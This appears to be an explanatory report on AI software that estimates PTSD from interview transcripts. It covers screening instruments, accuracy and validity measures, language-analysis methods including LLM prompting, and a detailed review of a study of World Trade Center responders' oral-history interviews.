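# AI Screening for PTSD from Interview Transcripts in Primary Care: The Evidence and Its Limits

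## What PTSD screening is and how its accuracy is judged

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric condition that some people develop after a traumatic event, such as an assault, a serious accident or combat. Its symptoms include lasting intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, negative mood and heightened arousal. Clinicians normally identify it by asking about symptoms, with a questionnaire or in a structured interview. Researchers have proposed software that instead uses only the words in a transcript of someone talking to estimate whether that person has PTSD or whether the symptoms will get worse. In this report, "transcript tool" means any such software, whatever its method. Proponents often suggest using these tools in primary care, the family doctors and general clinics that most people see first, because PTSD often goes unnoticed there.

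### The symptoms

The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses, groups the symptoms of PTSD into four clusters. Intrusion covers unwanted memories, nightmares, flashbacks, and strong distress or physical reactions to reminders of the event. Avoidance means staying away from the memories or from people, places and conversations that bring them back. Negative changes in thinking and mood include gaps in memory of the event, self-blame, persistent fear or shame, loss of interest, and a feeling of being cut off from others. Changes in arousal include irritability, recklessness, constant watchfulness, a strong startle response, and trouble concentrating or sleeping.

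Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025) set out the DSM-5 criteria for PTSD in *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*, which tests several transcript tools. A diagnosis requires at least one symptom of intrusion, one of avoidance, two of changed thinking and mood, and two of changed arousal. The person must also have been through a qualifying trauma and had symptoms for more than a month that cause real distress or difficulty in daily life. The previous edition, DSM-IV, grouped symptoms into only three clusters, with avoidance and emotional numbing together in one. Researchers still use questionnaires based on the older scheme, and Chen and colleagues' data rely on one.

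Most people who experience trauma do not develop PTSD. In England's 2023/4 national mental health survey, 34.8% of adults had experienced at least one major trauma, while 5.7% screened positive for PTSD in the past month (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, in the chapter *Posttraumatic stress disorder*). A transcript tool therefore cannot rely on descriptions of trauma alone to identify PTSD.

### How often primary care misses it

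The clearest figures from primary care come from *Screening for opioid use disorder and co-occurring depression and post-traumatic stress disorder* (Murray-Krezan, Dopp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 1,145 patients in the waiting rooms of four New Mexico family-practice clinics in early 2020. On a short questionnaire, 19.0% screened positive for PTSD, while the clinics' records for an earlier twelve months showed a PTSD diagnosis for 3.6% of patients. The gap was much narrower for depression, with 17.5% screening positive and 12.7% having a recorded diagnosis. This is probably in large part because the clinics already screened everyone for depression once a year but did not routinely screen for PTSD.

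The fivefold figure probably overstates the gap. The researchers compared clinic totals from two different periods and did not match any patient's answers to that patient's own notes. A positive screen is also not a diagnosis, so some of the 19.0% would not have had PTSD on a full interview. Still, about four in five positive screens would have to be wrong to close the gap.

A more recent figure points the same way, though it comes from the general population rather than clinic patients. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, only 18.9% of the adults in England who screened positive in 2023/4 said a professional had ever diagnosed them with PTSD. *Prevalence, Detection and Correlates of PTSD in the Primary Care Setting* (Greene, Neria and Gross, 2016) covers six older studies of detection by primary care physicians. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 52%, which is too wide a range to average.

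Chen and colleagues write that around 30% of PTSD cases go unrecognised in primary care, but this figure is best avoided because the review they cite covers specialist mental health services. *Undetected post-traumatic stress disorder in secondary-care mental health services* (Zammit, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) found that a median of 28.6% of all patients in those services had undetected PTSD, which is different from the share of PTSD cases that staff missed. Among patients who had PTSD on screening, a median of 11.5% had it recorded in their clinical notes, which suggests that even psychiatric services miss most cases.

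Part of the reason is that patients may not mention a trauma, or may not connect it with the complaint that brought them in, according to *Posttraumatic stress disorder in primary care* (2004). They tend not to raise the subject unprompted, but most adult patients were comfortable reporting trauma and symptoms on a primary care form in research cited by *Development and pilot testing of a five item traumatic stress screener*, a paper on screening adolescents.

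Primary care providers often know little about PTSD. In the survey behind *Addressing posttraumatic stress disorder in primary care*, they answered 41% of the PTSD knowledge questions correctly on average, and those who rated their own knowledge highly scored no better than the rest. For *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment*, Valentine, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) interviewed 22 staff at a large New England hospital that serves mostly low-income patients. The staff wanted better procedures for detection and referral, but they also named therapists' lack of time as a major barrier to treatment, which better screening alone would not fix.

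### Four tasks and three instruments

Assessing PTSD involves at least four separate tasks: screening, diagnosis, measuring severity and predicting the course of the illness. The US Military Health System's *Assessment for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024), a sheet for clinicians based on a 2023 guideline, recommends different instruments for the first three.

Screening sorts a large group, most of whom are well, into people who need a closer look and people who do not. The sheet recommends the Primary Care PTSD Screen for DSM-5 (PC-PTSD-5). The National Center for PTSD's *PC-PTSD-5* (2022) form, which patients fill in themselves, first asks whether they have ever experienced a traumatic event, such as a serious accident, an assault or a war. Anyone who answers no scores zero and stops. Everyone else answers five yes/no questions about the past month, on unwanted memories or nightmares,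 avoidance, being on guard, numbness, and guilt or blame. *PTSD Screener*, an entry in the PhenX Toolkit's catalogue of research measures, counts three yes answers as positive. It lists the screen as needing no specialised training and taking no more than 15 minutes on average, though five yes/no questions should take far less. The US Department of Veterans Affairs requires the screen in its primary care clinics, according to Tiet and Tiet's *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Primary Care PTSD for DSM-5 Screen (PC-PTSD-5)* (2024).

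Diagnosis determines whether a person meets all the criteria for PTSD, including trauma, duration and impairment. The Military Health System advises against basing a diagnosis on a screening score alone and suggests a structured interview such as the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS-5). Its 30 items cover the 20 symptoms, their onset and duration, the distress they cause and how much they interfere with daily life. *Clinician Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS-5)*, a page from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, restricts its use to clinicians, clinical researchers and trained paraprofessionals with a working knowledge of PTSD. The interview takes 45 to 60 minutes, as long as several ordinary appointments.

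Measuring severity produces a score that can rise as the patient gets worse and fall as the patient improves. The usual instrument is the PTSD Checklist (PCL), a questionnaire that patients complete on their own in five to ten minutes and a clinician then interprets. Scores from its different versions are not interchangeable. The DSM-IV versions, including the civilian form (PCL-C), have 17 items rated from 1 to 5, so totals run from 17 (no symptoms) to 85. The current version, the PCL-5, has 20 items rated from 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 (no symptoms) to 80.

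A severity score and a diagnosis can disagree. ISTSS's *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5* gives two ways to make a provisional PTSD diagnosis from PCL-5 answers. One applies a cut-off between 31 and 33 to the total score. The other counts each item rated 2 or higher as a symptom and follows the DSM-5 rule, which requires at least one intrusion symptom, one avoidance symptom, two mood symptoms and two arousal symptoms. A patient who rates just those six symptoms at 2, and everything else at 0, meets the symptom rule with a total of only 12. A patient who rates eight mood and arousal items at 4, and everything else at 0, scores 32 but doesn't meet the rule because they have no intrusion or avoidance symptoms. Software that estimates severity well may therefore do poorly at predicting diagnosis, and vice versa.

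A prediction that someone will develop PTSD can be checked only by following them up later. Psychiatric News' *Predicting PTSD in the ED Using Patient Narratives* (2026) describes one prediction tool, PREVIA, which analyses injured patients' accounts of how they came to be in the emergency department and estimates who will develop PTSD. Someone who crashed a car that morning cannot yet have PTSD from the crash, because the symptoms have to last more than a month. A tool that predicts PTSD well may therefore be no use for detecting current PTSD, or vice versa.

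### Measuring accuracy

Researchers judge a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, the measure they treat as the right answer. Suppose 100 patients talk to an interviewer, a tool flags some of them based on the transcripts, and a clinician then gives all 100 a CAPS-5 interview.

| | PTSD on CAPS-5 | No PTSD on CAPS-5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Tool clears | 4 | 68 | 72 |
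| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with PTSD whom the tool flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without PTSD whom it does not flag (68 of 80, or 85%). Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged people who have PTSD (16 of 28, or 57%). This figure matters most to a doctor interpreting a positive result, and it falls as PTSD becomes rarer among the people tested, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

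All three depend on the cut-off. Most tools produce a graded score, and a lower cut-off catches more cases but also produces more false positives. The National Center for PTSD says a higher cut-off on its own questionnaire may be preferable where false positives would use up scarce clinician time.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a single cut-off. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen person with PTSD a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented patients form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the tool gave only a yes or a no, it would rank 16 × 68 = 1,088 pairs correctly, rank 4 × 12 = 48 wrongly, and tie the other 464. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1,088 + 232) / 1,600, or 0.825. Graded scores would break the ties and raise or lower the AUC.

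A screening test can have a high AUC and still wrongly flag many people. Chen and colleagues gave a large language model interview transcripts and two worked examples, and it reached an AUC of 0.883. At the default cut-off, it flagged 93% of the people in the PTSD group, but only 48% of all the people it flagged were in that group. A much stricter cut-off brought both figures to 71% without changing the AUC.

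For severity scores, researchers usually report a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The square of r is the share of variance the two sets have in common, so an r of 0.5 means they share only 25%. Constant errors don't affect r. A tool that scored every patient 20 points too high on the PCL-5 would have the same r as it would without that error, but it would put many healthy people over the cut-off.

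These figures can only be as good as the reference standard behind them. The CAPS-5 is a good choice. *The Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale for DSM—5 (CAPS-5)* (2017) reports that, in samples of 165 and 207 military veterans, agreement between raters on the diagnosis ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But an hour of a clinician's time per participant is expensive, so many studies use a questionnaire instead. In Chen and colleagues' data, "PTSD" means that a person met the criteria on the PCL-C. A tool that scored perfectly on those data would have reproduced the questionnaire's results, including its errors.

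### Three kinds of validity

Accuracy figures show how well a tool matches its reference standard. Validity is the broader question of whether the tool's score means what its users think it means, and establishing it takes three separate checks.

A PTSD score from a transcript should correlate with a PTSD score from a questionnaire or an interview, which psychologists call convergent validity. The PCL-5 questionnaire offers a rough guide to how strong the correlation should be. When people fill it in twice, their two scores correlate at 0.74 to 0.85, according to ISTSS. A transcript tool that correlated with the PCL-5 at that level would match a person's PCL-5 score about as well as a second PCL-5 would.

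A tool should also distinguish PTSD from other conditions, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. Loss of interest, poor sleep and poor concentration count towards a PCL score but are also common in depression. In England, Wilson and colleagues found that 22.2% of people with a common mental health condition such as depression or an anxiety disorder screened positive for PTSD, compared with 1.1% of everyone else. Software that detected only general distress could therefore appear to detect PTSD reasonably well. Statistical specificity will not always reveal this problem, because if few people in a study have depression without PTSD, a tool can wrongly flag all of them and still correctly classify most participants without PTSD.

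A screening tool can also be judged by whether it predicts outcomes other than another symptom score, such as a later diagnosis, use of health care or loss of work. In the English survey, people who screened positive on the PCL-C were about five times as likely as others to have used a health service for a mental or emotional problem in the past year (53.7% against 10.8%). This is some evidence that the PCL-C measures something of consequence, but the service use came before the screening, so it does not show that the score predicts later use. A demanding test of a transcript tool is whether its score improves on the predictions of a questionnaire given the same day.

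### A conversation in place of a questionnaire

Researchers are testing whether analysis of a recorded conversation could replace a questionnaire in PTSD screening. In *The relationship between language features and PTSD symptoms*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach by pointing to problems with existing methods. Interviews like the CAPS-5 are long and complex. Questionnaire answers depend on the patient's mood, culture and sense of what others expect, and some people hide their distress because they fear stigma. Analysing language might be quick and less prone to such distortion.

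Saving time is a strong reason to prefer AI screening to the CAPS-5, but a weak reason to prefer it to the PC-PTSD-5, which is already short and needs no specialist. The argument about distortion is weaker than it seems, because a tool developed on PCL scores, as several of Chen and colleagues' were, can absorb any biases in those scores. A better argument is that patients may already be having the conversation that the software would analyze. Psychiatric News reports that emergency departments seldom use PTSD questionnaires because staff are short of time and worry about causing discomfort, but every patient answers some version of "What brought you to the ED?" Software could analyze that answer with almost no extra burden on anyone.

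PTSD is harder to detect from what patients say to a family doctor than from what they say in an emergency department, where they have just been hurt and are there to talk about it. A primary care patient with undetected PTSD may have come about back pain, and may be avoiding the subject of the trauma because avoidance is a symptom of PTSD. Either someone has to ask the patient to talk about the event, which is close to asking the opening question of the PC-PTSD-5, or the tool has to find signs of PTSD in talk about other things.

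## How software turns a transcript into a PTSD score

A transcript tool that only searched for mentions of nightmares and flashbacks would miss patients who don't bring them up. Psychologists have reasons to expect signs of PTSD in ordinary speech as well, and developers use five main methods to turn those signs into a score.

### Why speech might carry a signal

Rumination means dwelling passively on negative feelings, their causes and their consequences. In a model of PTSD by the psychologists Ehlers and Clark, people who interpret a traumatic memory very negatively become more distressed, and some cope by ruminating. Ruminating may be a form of avoidance, according to *Assessing Relations between PTSD's Dysphoria and Reexperiencing Factors and Dimensions of Rumination*. The person thinks about what the trauma meant and why it happened, but not about the event itself, and the symptoms get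 worse.

*World Trade Center responders in their own words* (Son, Clouston and colleagues, 2023) treats frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" as a sign of self-focused thinking, because people who ruminate probably talk about themselves a lot.

The evidence that rumination causes PTSD symptoms is mixed. In *The effects of rumination on mood and intrusive memories*, Zetsche, Ehring and Ehlers (2009) showed 101 healthy volunteers a video of the aftermath of serious road accidents, then randomly assigned them thinking tasks designed to produce rumination, integration of the memory or distraction. The rumination group recovered less from the sad mood the video caused, but the type of task had no significant overall effect on intrusive memories. A video is a weak substitute for a real trauma, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves the effect of rumination on intrusive memories unproven.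 *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress* explains that rumination also has a long-established link with depression, so a language marker of rumination may not be specific to PTSD.

Son and colleagues also use "we", "us" and "our" as a rough sign of support from other people, which can soften the effects of trauma. But a police officer who worked in a team has more occasion to say "we" than someone attacked alone. Word length is another measure, because intrusive memories and the effort of suppressing them take up mental capacity, which might leave people using shorter and simpler words. However, word length also reflects education and social class.

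Theory can sometimes explain opposite results. *Early Linguistic Markers of Trauma-Specific Processing Predict Post-trauma Adjustment* treats words like "cause" and "know" as a sign that someone is thinking the event through, while Yu and colleagues suggest that many such words may instead reflect mental load or confusion. Theory is therefore useful for choosing what to measure, but each marker still needs to be validated on data. First-person pronouns, for example, showed no overall link with PTSD symptoms in Yu and colleagues' meta-analysis.

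### Counting words with a dictionary

The simplest tools count words. The standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), uses a dictionary to sort words into categories such as death, negative emotion and first-person pronouns, then calculates the percentage of a text's words in each category.

In this invented example, a driver describes a crash from a year ago: "We crashed on the bridge, but nobody died. I don't have nightmares about it. These days I just take the long way round to work." The account has 25 words. "I" appears twice, so first-person singular words make up 8% of it, and "we" makes up 4%. A dictionary that lists "died" under death and "nightmares" under negative emotion would put each category at 4%.

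To turn these percentages into a PTSD score, researchers must fit a formula to data from people who have also completed a questionnaire. An invented formula for the DSM-IV PCL might start at 25, add 1.5 points for each percentage point of "I" words and subtract 1 point for each percentage point of "we" words. The driver would score 25 + 12 − 4 = 33.

Suppose the driver had instead said, "We crashed on the bridge, and somebody died. I still have nightmares about it," followed by the same last sentence. All four percentages and the score would be the same. Some dictionaries also count negations, but as a separate category that doesn't record what the speaker was denying. The best clue in the original account is the sentence that suggests the driver is avoiding the bridge, but none of its words belong to an obvious PTSD category.

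Short texts also make the percentages unstable. If the driver had said "I crashed" instead of "We crashed", the score would have risen from 33 to 43. In an interview of 10,000 words, about the median length in Son and colleagues' study, the same change would move the score by only 0.025 points.

Even without negation, software can put a word in the wrong category. *Interdisciplinary approach to identify language markers for post-traumatic stress disorder* (Quillivic, Gayraud and colleagues, 2024) examined French accounts of the 2015 Paris attacks. In the sentence "Ils sont venus de derrière" ("They came from behind"), LIWC counted "derrière" as a body word. The pronoun "on" was even harder to classify because it can mean "we", "someone" or people in general. The researchers trained small models to tell such meanings apart, using examples a linguist had labelled by hand. They also measured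 features that a word list cannot capture, such as the passive voice, false starts and repeated syllables.

False starts and hesitations are useful only if the transcript records them. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used the speech recognition model Whisper and warn that such software can omit words, invent text or miss a negation. If the software transcribed "I don't have nightmares" as "I have nightmares", no scoring method could recover the driver's actual words from the transcript.

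### Trait models trained on social media

A few hand-picked categories leave most of the words in a transcript unused, but trait models use many more. To build one, researchers collect writing from thousands of people who have also completed a psychological questionnaire, and an algorithm learns which language goes with high or low scores.

Son and colleagues used four existing models, for anxiety, depression, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) and extraversion. The developers of these models had trained them on about 29,000 people for anxiety and depression and about 65,000 for the two personality traits, mostly with social media posts. The models use up to three kinds of information:

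- how often each word or phrase of up to three words occurs, as a share of everything the person said;
- whether each word or phrase occurs at all;
- how much the person uses each of 2,000 topics, which are weighted groups of related words.

A statistical procedure groups words that tend to occur in the same texts into topics. One topic might contain "hospital", "doctor" and "surgery", and a person who used many of those words would score high on it. The model then combines all these features into a single number for each trait.

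Phrases partly solve the negation problem. "Don't have nightmares" is a three-word phrase, so a model can give it a different weight from "nightmares" alone. But this works only if enough people in the training data used that exact phrase.

Son and colleagues had interviews from only 124 people, too few to train such models, so they used the four existing ones unchanged. This protects against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small sample that do not recur elsewhere. The disadvantage is that the models estimate traits related to PTSD rather than PTSD itself, and they were trained on text people wrote online. A word like "fire" may suggest anger or excitement in an online post but just describe the job in a firefighter's interview.

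### Embeddings and a trained classifier

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Language models usually produce similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings. "I just take the long way round to work" and "I can't face that road" could therefore have similar embeddings, although they share almost no words.

Chen and colleagues removed the interviewer's words from each transcript and divided the rest into chunks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the most that the language model BERT can process at once. BERT turned each chunk into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists into one for the whole interview. In another version, SentenceBERT produced the lists from shorter chunks, and a small neural network reduced the averaged list to one number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network on interviews with people whose PCL-C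 results they knew.

The driver's account would fit in one BERT chunk, but treating each sentence as a chunk shows the arithmetic. With embeddings of only two numbers, the sentences might become (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.9). Their average is (0.4, 0.5). A very simple classifier might multiply the first number by 2 and the second by 3, add the results and subtract 2.5, which gives −0.2. The standard logistic formula then converts −0.2 into a score between 0 and 1:

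1 / (1 + e^0.2) = 0.45

The order of the sentences does not affect this result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide fragmented narratives, in which a person breaks off, jumps ahead and returns to the event. Such fragmentation may itself be a sign of PTSD. Order still matters within a chunk, so BERT can distinguish "I don't have nightmares" from "I have nightmares".

Averaging also dilutes the effect of a few relevant sentences in a long conversation. If the driver's three sentences were mixed with 17 other chunks whose numbers were all close to zero, the average would fall to (0.06, 0.075) and the score would drop from 0.45 to 0.10. This could be a serious problem in primary care, where a patient might spend most of an appointment talking about back pain.

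The classifier has to be trained on interviews with known PTSD results, which are scarce. Chen and colleagues had 189 interviews and kept a fifth for testing. With so few, it is hard to tell which language model produces the best embeddings. Chen and colleagues got the best results with LLaMA's embeddings in the first version of their paper, but ranked SentenceBERT's above them in the January 2026 revision.

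### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can score a transcript without any training on PTSD interviews. The user gives it the transcript and written instructions, which together are called a prompt. A prompt with no worked examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot.

Chen and colleagues told the model Llama 3.1 that it was an experienced psychiatrist, gave it the four DSM-5 symptom clusters and asked it to output 1 for PTSD or 0 for no PTSD. They left out the requirement for a traumatic event, partly because people are often reluctant to disclose one. The model therefore did not apply the full definition of PTSD.

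Before producing a one-digit answer, a language model gives every possible output a raw score. Chen and colleagues converted the raw scores for "0" and "1" into probabilities, which provide a graded score. If the driver's account received 2 for "0" and 1 for "1", the probability of "1" would be e¹ / (e² + e¹), or 0.27. This measures the weight the model gives "1" relative to "0". It can be read as the driver's chance of having PTSD only if someone has checked that about 27% of people with that score have it.

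Kaliosis and colleagues asked for a severity score instead. In one prompt, they requested a single total from 17 to 85, the range of the 17-item PCL. In another, they requested a score from 0 to 4 for each of four symptom groups, with reasons from the transcript. A plausible answer to the second prompt for the driver would be 0 for re-experiencing, because the driver denied having nightmares; 2 for avoidance, because of the detour; and 0 for the other two groups.

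That answer clearly improves on counting because it accounts for negation and scores avoidance, which the driver never names. But the two other zeros mean only that the driver didn't mention those symptoms, whereas a questionnaire would have included questions about them. The 2 for avoidance is also a guess, since the bridge may be closed.

To see how often such guesses are wrong, Kaliosis and colleagues had three graduate students check 359 claims from a Llama model's explanations of its scores for 50 transcripts. By majority vote, 95% of the claims were supported by what the person had said, but 11% involved an incorrect inference. This is fairly reassuring about the explanations, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score.

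Few-shot prompts add example transcripts with known results. Chen and colleagues used two extreme cases, the person with PTSD who had the highest PCL-C score and a person without PTSD who had the lowest. These examples show the model clear cases but not where to draw the line between them. Kaliosis and colleagues used three examples spread across the range of scores and found that they did not consistently help.

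Kaliosis and colleagues also tried adding background information to the prompt, for example that the questions concerned life after 9/11 or that most people score between 17 and 30. Such details can improve the estimates, but they make the prompt specific to one group of people. A family doctor's patients have been through many different traumas or none, and the distribution of their scores may be unknown.

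Companies can also update their models without notice. Kaliosis and colleagues chose settings meant to make the output repeatable and recorded the exact version of each model, but they warn that the behaviour of commercial models may still change. A clinic that used one could get a different score from the same transcript a year later.

### Ensembles and rescaling

An ensemble combines several models, often by averaging their scores. If a patient's true PCL score is 40 and two models estimate 34 and 48, the average of 41 is closer than either estimate. Averaging helps only when the models make different mistakes. If two models are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 7 points (10 divided by the square root of 2). If they always make the same errors, the average is still typically wrong by 10.

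The best ensemble that Kaliosis and colleagues tested averaged the predictions of two very different models. One was GPT-5, a large language model that they prompted without training it on PTSD interviews. The other was a much smaller model trained on embeddings and PCL scores. Ensembles of very similar models gained little.

Rescaling deals with scores that bunch too closely around the average. Few patients then get an estimate above a cut-off such as 44 on the PCL, even if many have severe symptoms. Kaliosis and colleagues corrected this in two steps. They first applied a square-root formula to the scores to even out their variability. After the model had made its estimates, they stretched them to match the real mean and spread:

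new score = (estimate − mean of estimates) / (spread of estimates) × (spread of real scores) + mean of real scores

Suppose the estimates have a mean of 30 and a spread (standard deviation) of 6, while real PCL scores have a mean of 30 and a spread of 12. A patient with an estimate of 39 is 1.5 spreads above the mean, so the new score is 1.5 × 12 + 30 = 48, which is over the cut-off.

When a model has only weak evidence about a patient, staying close to the average is the best way to keep errors small, so bunching isn't always a fault. In the example above, if the estimates correlated with real scores at 0.5, stretching them would increase the typical error from 10.4 points to 12. Rescaling helps most when a model's original estimates are badly off. In Kaliosis and colleagues' zero-shot tests, it cut the average error of a Llama model from 10.95 points to 8.25 but raised GPT-5's from 7.89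 to 8.49.

The correction also requires knowing the real mean and spread of the scores, as Kaliosis and colleagues point out. If a clinic adjusted its patients' estimates to match the scores of 9/11 responders, the patients' average severity would equal the responders', however healthy the patients were.

### Turning a score into a yes or no

A clinic has to decide whom to follow up, so someone must choose a threshold. The driver's embedding score of 0.45 is negative at a threshold of 0.5 but positive at 0.4.

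Researchers sometimes choose the threshold that works best on the same people they use to test the tool, which makes the tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool gives random scores to four patients, two of whom have PTSD. When the patients are ranked from highest score to lowest, those with and without PTSD can fall in six equally likely patterns. In one, both patients with PTSD come first, and a threshold in the middle classifies all four patients correctly. In three others, the best threshold gets three right, and in the last two it gets two right. On average, the tool appears to be 71% accurate, while a threshold fixed in advance would average 50%. The effect shrinks with more patients but doesn't disappear.

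Chen and colleagues' few-shot model reached 71% sensitivity and positive predictive value after they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.985, the point at which the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal. Finding that point requires knowing who has PTSD, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate group of people for doing so, so the 71% figures are probably optimistic. The new threshold may also be fragile, because at 0.985 the model gives "1" about 66 times the probability of "0", and a different prompt or model version could easily shift scores that extreme.

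Choosing a prompt can cause the same problem. Kaliosis and colleagues compared 32 combinations of background information, examples and scoring format, and the best result will be partly due to luck. With 1,437 people in their data, the effect is probably small, but it could be large in a study of a few dozen patients.

Researchers can test a tool fairly by making every choice about it before the test begins. They can train it on one group of people, choose its threshold on a second and measure its accuracy on a third. In *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, researchers developed their models on 1,437 people, preregistered them by putting the finished versions on record, and then tested them on 346 new people.

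## The 9/11 oral-history study and its follow-up

Researchers can also keep a test fair by using models that someone else has already built. Son and colleagues did this in their study of people who responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. They applied four existing trait models to transcripts of interviews about the attacks to see whether the scores matched the severity of each responder's PTSD symptoms around the time of the interview, and whether they predicted how the symptoms would change over the next several years. *Psychological Medicine* published the paper online in June 2021 and in print in February 2023. Son and colleagues suggest that language scores could help with screening in primary care, but the study was small and did not test screening accuracy.

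### The responders and their interviews

The participants belonged to a health programme at Stony Brook University in New York that has monitored World Trade Center responders since 2002. Members come in about once a year, and most are not seeking treatment. Ringwald, Feltman and colleagues (2025), in *Stress dynamics that maintain posttraumatic stress disorder across 20 years*, liken these visits to routine primary care check-ups. The programme is therefore a better stand-in for primary care than a psychiatric clinic, although all its members went through the same disaster.

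The oral-history project relied on volunteers, most of whom heard about it by word of mouth or from flyers at the programme. The 124 participants seem to have had more symptoms than other members. Their average score on the DSM-IV version of the PCL was 33.7, almost half a standard deviation above the average of 27.6 among the 7,308 members in Ringwald and colleagues' study. This is slightly surprising, because people with PTSD might avoid spending an hour talking about the attacks. Perhaps those most affected by the attacks felt they had more to tell.

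The interviews took place between 2010 and 2018, on average 10.3 years after the attacks. Clinical staff trained in guided interviewing asked the responders what they remembered of the attacks, what work they did at the site, what they went through in the following weeks and how the disaster had affected their lives. The interviewers encouraged responders to talk about whatever was most important to them. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the median responder said 10,254 words. Son and colleagues write that 200 words can be enough for a reliable score, but they did not test samples that short.

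The interviews were not specifically about mental health, as Son and colleagues point out, but asking responders how the disaster has affected their lives invites them to describe symptoms. A responder who mentions sleeping badly or seeing a therapist gives the software much more direct evidence than pronouns do. The researchers did not check whether their measures would still work without such passages, so the results provide little evidence of how well the measures would work in conversations on other subjects.

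### From 124 people to 75

Son and colleagues first required a valid PCL score within two years of the interview and at least one from before it, which left 113 people. Most of those they excluded had only recently joined the programme. To study change, they also required at least three PCL scores from two years or more after the interview, which left 75.

Some of this loss was unavoidable because the journal received the paper in November 2020, before anyone interviewed in 2018 could have had three yearly check-ups. The 75 closely resembled the original group in sex (92% vs. 90% men), occupation (49% vs. 48% police) and average age (53 vs. 55). The paper doesn't report whether their symptoms were also similar.

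Health Exec's trade article *AI guides treatment of World Trade Center responders suffering post-traumatic stress* wrongly described the 113 participants as having at least one PTSD diagnosis. They only needed a valid PCL score, so even someone who scored 17, which means no symptoms, would have qualified. *Chronic Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Comorbid Cognitive and Physical Impairments*, another study of World Trade Center responders, counts a score of 44 or more as probable PTSD. The oral-history average was about ten points lower, so most participants probably did not have PTSD. Health Exec also wrote that the researchers had trained the tools on the interviews, but the models came from elsewhere. Both errors make the study sound more like a test of a diagnostic tool than it was.

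### Measuring language and change

Son and colleagues used nine language measures. Four were the trait models' scores for anxiety, depression, neuroticism and extraversion. Three were the shares of "I" words, "we" words and articles such as "the". They took articles as a sign of interest in concrete things. The last two were average word length and total word count.

For current severity, the researchers compared each measure with the PCL score taken closest to the interview, though the two could be up to two years apart. Symptoms can change in that time, so the link between a person's language and their symptoms on the same day may be somewhat stronger than the researchers found.

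Measuring later change took two steps. The researchers first fitted a straight line to each responder's PCL scores:

PCL score = starting level + slope × years since the interview

A person's trajectory is the slope of their scores, in points per year. Each person had at least four scores, including the one from around the interview, and the last came an average of 5.5 years after the interview.

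Suppose a responder scored 40 at the interview and then 38, 33 and 37 after two, four and six years. The best-fitting line falls by 0.7 points a year, so this person counts as improving. If the last score had been 43 instead of 37, the line would rise by 0.2 points a year and the person would count as getting worse.

The second step was a regression across the 75 people, which the researchers ran for each language measure:

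slope = constant + a × language measure + b × PCL score at interview + effects of age, sex, occupation and time since the attacks

They standardized all the variables. If a is 0.30, a responder who is one standard deviation above average on the language measure has a slope 0.30 standard deviations higher than the other variables would predict.

Son and colleagues write that anxious language predicted worsening symptoms. Strictly, they found that responders who used more of it had higher symptom slopes than otherwise similar responders, and a higher slope can still be negative. If most responders are improving by a point a year, someone who improves by half a point has a higher slope. Some of the responders who used more anxious language may therefore have been improving slowly.

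### What the language measures predicted

The table shows the coefficients that Son and colleagues report, with 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted ones. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. Asterisks mark results that were still statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures.

| Language measure | Current severity | Current severity, adjusted | Later slope | Later slope, adjusted |
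|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.41) | 0.16 | 0.30* (0.08 to 0.49) |
| Depression | 0.38* | 0.32* (0.10 to 0.51) | 0.00 | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Neuroticism | 0.32* | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.46) | 0.07 | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.40) |
| Extraversion | −0.10 | −0.15 (−0.37 to 0.08) | 0.17 | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.39) |
| "I" words | 0.31* | 0.31* (0.09 to 0.51) | 0.00 | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
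| "We" words | −0.05 | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.13) | −0.36* | −0.36* (−0.54 to −0.15) |
| Articles | −0.09 | −0.06 (−0.28 to 0.17) | −0.16 | −0.23 (−0.43 to 0.00) |
| Word length | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.25) | −0.36* | −0.35* (−0.53 to −0.13) |
| Word count | 0.22 | 0.20 (−0.02 to 0.41) | 0.06 | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.36) |

Responders with more severe symptoms around the time of the interview used more depressive language (0.32) and more "I" words (0.31). Those who used more anxious language had higher slopes in their later symptoms (0.30), while those who used more "we" words (−0.36) or longer words (−0.35) had lower slopes, meaning they tended to improve more.

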